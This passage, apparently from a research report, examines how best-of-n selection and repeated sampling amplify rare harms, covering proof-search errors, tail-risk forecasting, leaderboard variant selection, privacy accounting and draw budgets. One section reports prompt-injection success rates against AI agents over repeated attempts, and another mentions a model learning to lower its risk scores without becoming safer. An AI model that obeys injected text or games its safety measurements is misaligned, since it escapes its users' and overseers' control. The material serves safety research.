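Mistakes in formalizing problems matter most when genuine solutions are rare. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an agent searched for proofs of 353 formalized Erdős problems and resolved nine. If 1% of the formal statements had been trivially provable by mistake, three or four of the nine proofs would not have solved the original problems.

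Errors can also make a statement impossible to prove. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 such problems in a standard benchmark, and no number of retries can solve them. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports that when its system was given a false statement, it proved the negation, so the researchers knew to repair the problem.

A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the informal argument it was meant to check is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave ChatGPT-6 an incorrect proof of a true theorem and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof that used a different argument.

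For software, formal specifications can catch much of what tests miss. When agents in *SWE-Proof* wrote their own specifications, the auditor's tests lowered the pass rate by 27.0 points if the specifications were in structured English and by 0.1 points if they were formal. But formal specifications can also be too weak. *Re:Form* (2025) analyzed 115 failures by a model that writes specifications for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier could not confirm the result in 51 cases, the specifications were weak in 60, and they required nothing in four. Retrying until the verifier accepts would filter out the 51 and keep many of the others.

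*DafnyCert* (2026) offers a way to detect weak specifications, which it defines as those that two programs can satisfy while returning different outputs for the same valid input. An operator who keeps drawing after the first pass can look for such pairs. If one program for the emergency queue schedules patients and another deletes them, running both on the same queue exposes the missing requirement. The comparison can't expose it if every passing program deletes patients, because the outputs agree.

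## Records from deployed systems and public leaderboards

The number of answers drawn from a deployed service depends on its users, whereas researchers choose the number in an experiment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At that volume, a harm that occurs once in a million queries happens thousands of times a day. Developers can't test on that scale before release, so they have to estimate the rate of rare behaviour from much smaller samples.

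### Forecasting the worst query

A single answer either shows a behaviour or doesn't, but every query has some probability of producing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's *elicitation probability*. One hospital's request might produce the harmful plan once in 100,000 drafts, while another hospital's wording produces it once in 100. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use a small set of m queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number n:

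1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m queries, either from the probabilities the model gives to each word or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and note for each one the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

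The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family, which makes the relation in step 4 approximately linear.

A straight line means that the magnitude of ln p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests shows that the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more tenfold increases in n reduce it to 4.5 and then to about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 requests should produce the harmful plan about once in 2,400 drafts.

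In their main test, Jones and colleagues generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran them on four Claude models. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The errors were less lopsided than the simpler method's: 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

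To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which leaves out other wordings of the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a key term. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

All this assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method can fail even when this assumption holds. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts written by real users and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

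They trace the error to three sources. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. A curved tail can push it either way. The dangerous source is a kind of query too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. If nearly all the risk lies in 1 request in 1,000, a test of 100 requests will probably contain only safe ones, and the line then fits only those.

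A better forecasting method can't help if the common queries contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model until its worst scores lie near the line. In an artificial game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a milder version of the fine-tuning reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements that weren't used in training, because the model could learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

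### Measuring rare rates directly

To measure the effect of asking repeatedly, Angell and colleagues put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models and had another model judge the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
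| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes also accumulate over 10,000 answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than this. If mistakes were equally likely on every answer, their rate could be no more than about 2 in 100,000, and they would explain little of the figure for Llama-3.1-8B.

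Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this altered model. To correct for the change, they divide each harmful answer's weight by its density ratio, which is how many times more likely the altered model is to write that answer than the original. Suppose the altered model writes a harmful answer 10% of the time, the original does so once in 10,000, and every harmful answer has a density ratio of 1,000. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about half a million answers to find as many. Real density ratios vary between answers, which makes the estimate noisier, and the measured reduction in sampling was a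 factor of 10 to 20.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) reach rare events in stages. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, and repeat. If every stage keeps the top tenth, five stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model produces extremely long output. But the prompts are strings of tokens from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

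OpenAI's approach stays closer to real use by replaying past conversations with a new model before its release and counting how often the model misbehaves (Williams et al., 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). According to Williams and colleagues' summary, a study of GPT-5.4 looked at the types of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. gmagazine reports that the method's median error was a factor of 1.5 and that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

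At a billion messages a day, something that happens once in 200,000 messages happens 5,000 times a day. The replay also has to include any selection the product performs. If the test draws one reply per message and the product picks the best of 100, a behaviour just below the limit of detection could reach users in almost 1 in 2,000 messages.

### Failure rates by number of attempts

Some developers' safety documents record the results of repeated attacks. The most detailed figures concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or file to try to take control of an AI agent that reads it. In a comparison of four large developers, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic published success rates by number of attempts, while OpenAI published a single score.

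The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that prompt injection attacks on Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The table makes the same comparison for later models, using Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Every row is for a model with extended reasoning on.

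| Model and setting | Attempts | Success rate per attempt | Predicted if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser, with safeguards | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, no safeguards | 10 | 31.5% | 98% | 62.8% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 200 | 2.09% | 99% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 7.03% | over 99.9% | 57.5% |
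| Opus 4.7, computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 0.46% | 60% | 7.1% |

The prediction is too high in every row, and the error is largest where there are many attempts. Differences in difficulty are enough to explain this, as they were for coverage.

The last row is an extreme case, with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, or 2,800 attempts in all. A rate of 0.46% is 13 successes, and 7.1% is one scenario out of 14, so all 13 successes came from the same scenario. Attackers succeeded there about once in 15 attempts, while all 200 attempts at each of the other 13 scenarios failed. Neither the average rate nor the formula for independent attempts describes any of the scenarios.

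Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, raising the figures above what independent attempts would give. The attempts in these tests are adaptive, and for some tests the evaluators chose attacks that had already worked on other models, so the attempts are not a random sample of what a deployed agent will meet. The published rates reflect both this learning and the differences between scenarios, and separating the two requires the results of each attempt in order.

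A single-attempt success rate is also a poor guide to which system better resists repeated attacks. In the coding test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded three times as often per attempt as attacks on Opus 4.7 (7.03% against 2.34%), but after 200 attempts the rates were similar, at 57.5% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Opus 4.7. In the computer-use test, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the rate per attempt on Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the rate after 200 attempts rose from 50% to 57.1%. Anthropic explains that one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, which moved the result by seven percentage points because there were only 14 scenarios.

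The success rate of repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in one coding environment. In a computer-use test without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% at the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

A system that has resisted every recorded attack may still be vulnerable. With extended reasoning on, Claude Mythos Preview resisted all 200 attempts in each of the 40 coding scenarios. If those 8,000 attempts were independent draws, the success rate would be below 0.04% with 95% confidence. If attempts within a scenario mostly succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 40 observations, and up to 7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Willison (2026) similarly notes that 6,000 failed attempts in a public challenge don't guarantee safety against someone with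 a more sophisticated approach.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies can also apply best-of-n to whole models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of the opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the version they chose to release.

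Singh and colleagues scraped about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate vision leaderboard. Google had tested ten. They consider these figures conservative. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

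If each variant's score is its real strength plus random voting error, the highest of n scores is too high on average, even when all n variants are identical. Singh and colleagues estimated this effect with a simulation, but their paper gives incompatible results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

They also ran a small experiment on the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

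LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the bias. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

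The objection about the copies is correct, because a 17-point gap between them could easily arise by chance. Their margins were around ±21 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. But an operator can exploit noise without a significant difference. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's own figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for models with more votes. The expected bias grows very slowly with the number of variants and falls with the square root of the number of votes, so the two sides' figures are closer than they look.

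LMArena's feedback document, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes voting error with real differences between variants, and that finding the best variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark. Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the voting error has a standard deviation of 5. The top scorer will score about 22 points above the average variant. Four fifths of that lead is real, and the rest is luck that a new set of votes would remove.

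"Real" here means only that Arena users prefer the model's answers. Their preference is itself a proxy score, and new votes from the same kind of user can't correct for any difference between what they like and what makes a model useful elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found some evidence of such a difference. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result isn't evidence about how people vote.

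The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say only a few companies seemed to know they could test many variants. LMArena says any developer may test many, subject to capacity, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

Arena still lets companies test multiple unreleased variants and receive the results privately, under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026). If a company then releases one of them, Arena marks that variant's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes address the luck in the winning score. But readers of the leaderboard still can't tell whether a model was the only candidate or the best of 27, and the standard corrections for multiple tests require the number of candidates.

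### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that 10,000 AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours, and that formal verification took another 17. The agents' work came to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for a single agent.

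The formula for best-of-10,000 assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to agents that build on one another's work. Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题* describes the process as a closed loop of construction, correction and verification. Suppose a proof needs five difficult steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of getting each one right. An agent working alone completes all five once in 10 billion attempts on average, so 10,000 isolated agents would have about a one-in-a-million chance of a proof. If the agents share each step as soon as one of them has verified it, they need about 100 attempts per step on average, or 500 in total. Sharing verified steps has the same effect as selecting at every step of a plan, and it makes a rare combination of harmful steps easier to reach in the same way.

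Sharing can also make the effective number of draws smaller than the number of agents. If all 10,000 adopt the same mistaken idea early, they explore little more than one agent would. The number of agents is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much selection took place. To estimate the amount of selection, an outsider would need to know which results the agents shared, when they shared them and how many attempts each agent abandoned.

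Developers of everyday services seldom publish how many answers their systems draw across all users, how many of those a scoring rule discards, or how often people ask again. Suppose a provider answers a billion requests for plans in a year and learns that 1,000 of the plans it returned were harmful. If it draws one plan per request, the model writes a harmful plan once in a million drafts. If it draws 100 and the scoring rule always selects a harmful plan when there is one, the model writes one only once in 100 million drafts. The incident reports would look the same in both cases, but dropping the selection step would prevent 99% of the harm in the second case and none in the first.

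## How statistics and data privacy account for repeated selection

A scientist who runs twenty tests and reports the most striking result has selected it from twenty. A statistics office that publishes many tables from one census reveals a little more about each person with every table. Statisticians and privacy researchers have methods to account for this repetition, and some of these methods also work for draws from an AI system.

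### The winner's inflated score

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that picking the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The effect is smaller when the true values differ. When they are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, a figure that Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised from 0.22.

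In the emergency department example, if the plans' true savings in waiting time have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the simulation adds independent errors with the same standard deviation, the winner of best-of-10 has a predicted saving of 22 minutes over an average draft but a true saving of 11. With best-of-100, the predicted saving is 35 minutes and the true saving is 18. Drawing more plans widens the gap between predicted and true savings, but it also produces better plans, so the curse is a different problem from overoptimization.

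Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand. Here the manager would halve every predicted saving. That makes the forecast correct on average but doesn't change the winner, so the plan that turns patients away stays on top. If the simulation is less reliable for some plans, the adjustment shrinks their predicted savings more, which can change the ranking.

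### One risk budget for many calls

The *Bonferroni correction* keeps the chance of any false positive in K tests at or below δ by limiting each test's false-positive rate to δ/K. The tests needn't be independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

By the same sum, the total risk from the harmful plan stays below 1% for up to about 1,000 draws across all operators. They could divide these draws into ten calls of best-of-100, each with a risk of 0.1%, or in some other way. The table assumes normally distributed scores.

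| Use of 1,000 draws | Plans delivered | Average gain in score per plan (standard deviations) | Chance of any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single drafts | 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Best-of-2 | 500 | 0.56 | 1% |
| Best-of-10 | 100 | 1.54 | 1% |
| Best-of-100 | 10 | 2.51 | 1% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1 | 3.24 | 1% |

If gains add up across hospitals, best-of-2 produces more than ten times the total gain of best-of-100 for the same risk. A shared budget therefore favours mild selection for many users, although each hospital alone would prefer a large n.

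Dividing the budget equally requires knowing the number of calls in advance. *Alpha spending* avoids this by giving each test its own share of the allowed error rate, which statisticians call alpha. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use it for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and must show that each change is an improvement. One of their schedules gives test number k an error rate of δ/[k(k + 1)], so the total never exceeds the allowed rate δ, however many tests are run. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* halves the share with each new test.

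Such schedules work much less well for draws. With a total of 1,000 draws, the k(k + 1) schedule allows 500 for the first call, 166 for the second and 83 for the third, but less than one from the 32nd call onwards. If the share halves each time, the draws run out after nine calls. A statistician can meet a stricter error rate by collecting more data, and the amount needed grows slowly. Under a formula in Wu and colleagues' paper, the hundredth test has an error rate about 5,000 times stricter than the first but needs only about twice as much data to detect the same improvement nine times out of ten. Each draw, by contrast, has a fixed risk of 1 in 100,000, which the operator can't reduce by waiting for more data.

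The bookkeeping rules carry over better. Wu and colleagues deduct each test's share before anyone sees the result. Failed and interrupted attempts count, and restarting the program must not reset the counter. A manager under the same rules couldn't discard a disappointing batch and count the next one as the first.

The budget also makes real improvements easier to miss. In one of their simulations, a test with a 5% error rate detected a small real improvement 29% of the time. At the stricter error rate for the tenth test, with the same limit on data, the detection rate fell below 5%. In simulated sequences of 40 rounds, the budget cut the share of runs with any mistaken change from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference, and the system performed worse in the end with the budget than without it.

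### Differential privacy and composition

*Differential privacy* limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. Like the quantilizer's limit, this is a limit on a density ratio. It compares the same algorithm's outputs on two data sets rather than outputs before and after selection.

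In differential privacy, the privacy losses from separate results add up, a property called *composition*. If each result has a privacy loss of at most ε = 0.1, one result can be at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely with a person's record as without it. For ten results from the same data, the limit is e^1, or about 2.7, and for a hundred it is e^10, or about 22,000.

An operator could keep the same kind of running total for a plan built in stages, adding ln n for every best-of-n selection that shapes it. A limit of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, would allow one best-of-1,000 selection among whole plans or a best-of-10 selection at each of three steps. Either way, no complete plan becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

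Copyright research shows what can go wrong when a safeguard limits each answer but not their combined effect. Near access-freeness, a proposed safeguard against copying, requires that a model's answer to any prompt be at most 2^k times as likely as under a model that never saw the protected work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet this condition and still let a user copy its training data word for word by asking many questions. A model that correctly reports one bit of a text is only twice as likely to give that answer as a model that guesses. After 1,000 such questions, the user has 1,000 correct bits, which guessing would produce once in 2^1000 attempts.

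### Why a random number of runs helps privacy

Developers usually train a model several times with different settings and keep the best version. If each run is ε-differentially private and they publish the best of m runs, composition gives a total privacy loss of up to mε. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show that the loss is that large for some algorithms.

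For example, suppose an algorithm gives a poor result 52.5% of the time with a certain patient's record and 47.5% of the time without it. The ratio is 1.105, so ε is 0.1. The best of ten runs is poor only if all ten are, which happens 0.16% of the time with the record and 0.06% without it. That ratio is 2.7, so ε is 1 for a poor winner, ten times its value for a single run.

Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, avoid this by making the number of runs random. After each run, the algorithm stops with probability γ and returns the best result so far, so it averages 1/γ runs. They prove that the total loss is at most 3ε, however small γ is. In the example with an average of ten runs, the winner is poor 10.0% of the time with the record and 8.3% without it, a ratio of only 1.2. A poor winner now usually means the search stopped early, so it reveals little about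 the patient. Papernot and Steinke reduce the loss to 2ε with a different distribution for the number of runs.

It would be convenient if the same trick removed the factor of n from the bound on hidden cost, but it doesn't. Liu and Talwar's proof gives the exact probability of each output. For an output of base probability p that beats all others, it is

p / [γ + (1 − γ)p],

which is close to p/γ when p is small. The factor 1/γ is the average number of draws. If the manager draws 100 plans on average, the harmful plan still becomes about 100 times as likely as in a single draft.

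Both results are correct because they compare different things. The privacy guarantee compares two selected outputs, so the factor of 100 appears on both sides and cancels. If one patient's record makes the harmful plan 10% more likely in a single draft, the increase is still about 10% after selection, so an observer learns little about the patient. The hospital compares a selected plan with an unselected one, so the factor of 100 remains.

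Choosing another distribution for the number of draws doesn't help either. If K is the random number of draws, the density of the winner's rank u is the average of K · u^(K−1), an expression that also appears in Papernot and Steinke's analysis. At the top rank (u = 1), this density equals the average of K. For example, Best-of-Poisson has a limit of μ + 1, its average number of draws.

Randomizing the number of draws also makes the search less useful. With Liu and Talwar's stopping rule and an average of 100 draws, the winner's mean rank is 0.963, about the same as for best-of-26, but rare harms can still be about 100 times as likely as in a single draw. The number of runs is even less predictable under the distribution with a privacy loss of 2ε. When the average is 100, the most likely number is one and there is a 60% chance of fewer than 50, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023).

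A weaker definition of privacy allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ. *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Accounting across Interactive Computations* (2023) explains that, under this definition, the loss from taking the best of a fixed number of runs depends on ε and δ but not on the number of runs. This doesn't help the hospital, because a δ of 0.1% is large enough to allow the harmful plan from best-of-100.

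### Reusing a test set

Random stopping applies to searches that don't learn from earlier results. When each attempt depends on the last, an analyst can gradually fit a model to the data meant to test it. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with pure noise. A simulated analyst received 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from them. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

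Their remedy, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the test set:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout compares its average on the training set with its average on the test set.
3. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two agree.
4. Otherwise, it returns the test figure with random noise added.

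The number of checks it can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the test set, but the number that may fail step 3 grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) lists this as a limitation and proposes returning only yes or no.

The companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives a simpler bound based on counting. An analyst who has received k bits of information from the test set has at most 2^k possible next analyses. If each of them, fixed in advance, would be misleading with probability β, the risk that the one the analyst chooses is misleading is at most 2^k · β.

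An operator can use this bound to limit feedback to a coding agent. Suppose the hidden tests are a random sample that a given defective program would pass once in a million times. After ten pass/fail verdicts, the bound on a false pass is about 0.1%. If the agent instead sees the separate results of 20 tests after one submission, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Less feedback gives a better guarantee but leaves the agent with less information for fixing real mistakes.

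Thresholdout protects only against fitting the chance features of a test set. If every simulated day in the hospital's test data leaves out the patients whom staff turn away, Thresholdout will report the predicted wait accurately, and the harmful plan will still score best.

### Risk budgets for AI agents

Several recent proposals apply budgets to AI systems. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a shared budget for harm that a group of agents can't undo. Before an agent acts, the system estimates the loss that would remain after any recovery, deducts it from the budget and blocks the action if too little is left. The budget covers all of an organisation's agents, so limits on single actions no longer have to protect the whole organisation.

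Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate a total loss of $250,000. When a price alert prompted them all to buy at once, every order was within its limit, but the total loss averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times. The shared account kept the loss within the company's limit in every run, but it also blocked 86% of the orders that followed the alert.

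The result depended on accurate risk estimates. When the system counted half the true risk, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When it counted four times the true risk, agents could carry out only 5% of the business they proposed. A budget of draws has the same weakness, because a draft plan for turning patients away and a draft lunch menu both count as one draw. If the provider believes the base risk is 1 in 100,000 but it is really 1 in 50,000, the 1,000 draws carry a risk of 2%.

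Insurance offers a similar model. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), each action has a price based on its possible cost, and a reserve must cover that price before the agent may proceed. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves that the total charge for the actions carried out stays within the starting budget with high probability, as long as the estimated prices are high enough. These systems charge for the actions an agent carries out without recording whether each was the only candidate or the best of 10,000.

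Work on best-of-n itself mostly sets limits for a single call. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the benefit of several values of n and returns to n = 1 if the data don't support an improvement. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) bounds how much selection can amplify a safety filter's errors, and the bound doesn't grow with n. It leaves repeated searches that learn from feedback to future work.

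Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) come closest to a draw budget in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They estimate how many answers a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one, and suggest using that number to set usage limits. Their method borrows from medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. Similarly, if 100 draws for a prompt produce no unsafe answer, they still show that the first one comes later than that. The method gives the number of answers that the model can give safely in, say, 90% of cases. For a 99% target, the number for the hospital's prompt would be about 1,000, the same as the budget above.

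Davidov and colleagues' guarantee allows answers to depend on earlier ones, but it requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the tested ones and a separate model to detect unsafe answers. The guarantee also treats each prompt separately. No proposal from 2025 or 2026 seems to count draws across all of a system's users.

### Four ways to limit total draws

A *shared draw budget* limits the chance of any harm to the number of draws times the base risk, regardless of who makes them. Divided among 1,000 hospitals, the budget allows one draft each, but if it is first come, first served, ten hospitals can use it all. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler saw a similar problem in their simulation when one rogue process used up the common account. When each process had its own smaller account, 89% of a well-behaved process's work went through, up from 48%. Renewing the budget lets the risk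 accumulate again, so a limit of 1% per week allows a risk of 41% over a year.

The budget has to cover the whole system. If each account has its own 1,000 draws, someone with 50 accounts can make 50,000 draws and has a 39% chance of getting the harmful plan. Preventing this requires checking who is behind each account. Reworded requests still count toward the budget, but rewording can make each draw riskier than the budget allows for. Showing that one prompt's risk is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean test drafts, which is 300 times the number of draws the budget then allows.

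Logs that link retries let an operator count draws across sessions. If a plan was the best of 50 sessions with 100 draws each, the linked logs show 5,000 effective draws, while the record of the final session shows only 100. The logs don't limit selection directly, but the operator could require a careful human review above some number of draws. The main drawback is reduced privacy, since the provider has to keep a history of what people asked and which answers they rejected. A user can break the link by opening another account or by rewording the request enough that it looks new. The provider also can't see a choice made elsewhere, as when a manager pastes 50 winning plans into a document and picks one.

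With *one fixed answer for a repeated query*, asking again produces no new draws. A manager who sends the same request 50 times gets the same best-of-100 winner each time, so the risk stays at 0.1% instead of rising to 4.9%, as it would over 50 fresh sessions. Using separate accounts makes no difference if the answer depends only on the text of the request. Changing one word produces a new draw unless the provider treats requests with the same meaning as identical, in which case some people will get answers to slightly different questions from the ones they asked. Users also can't replace a poor answer by asking again. If the stored answer is the harmful plan, every hospital that asks will receive it, which is worst where hospitals rely on one another as backups.

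*Selecting once over whole plans* keeps the density ratio of a complete plan at n, whereas selecting at each of T steps can raise it to n^T. For example, a manager who picks the best of 100 plans on Monday and then the best of 100 ways to finish it on Wednesday can make a particular combination up to 10,000 times as likely. A provider that checks each request separately won't see this if the manager sends the two halves as unrelated requests or from two accounts. But selecting only once gives up much of the benefit of selection, as the five-step example showed, and the manager can't choose again when circumstances change.

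All four measures fail if someone has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that define it. The copy runs on other computers, where the provider cannot see its draws, and its owner can remove any counter built into the software. Only a lower base risk would still protect against harm, because it is part of the weights themselves. If the developer reduced the probability of the harmful plan to 1 in 10 million per draw before releasing the model, a 1% limit on total risk would allow 100,000 draws. The lower probability would also apply to every copy until somebody retrained it.
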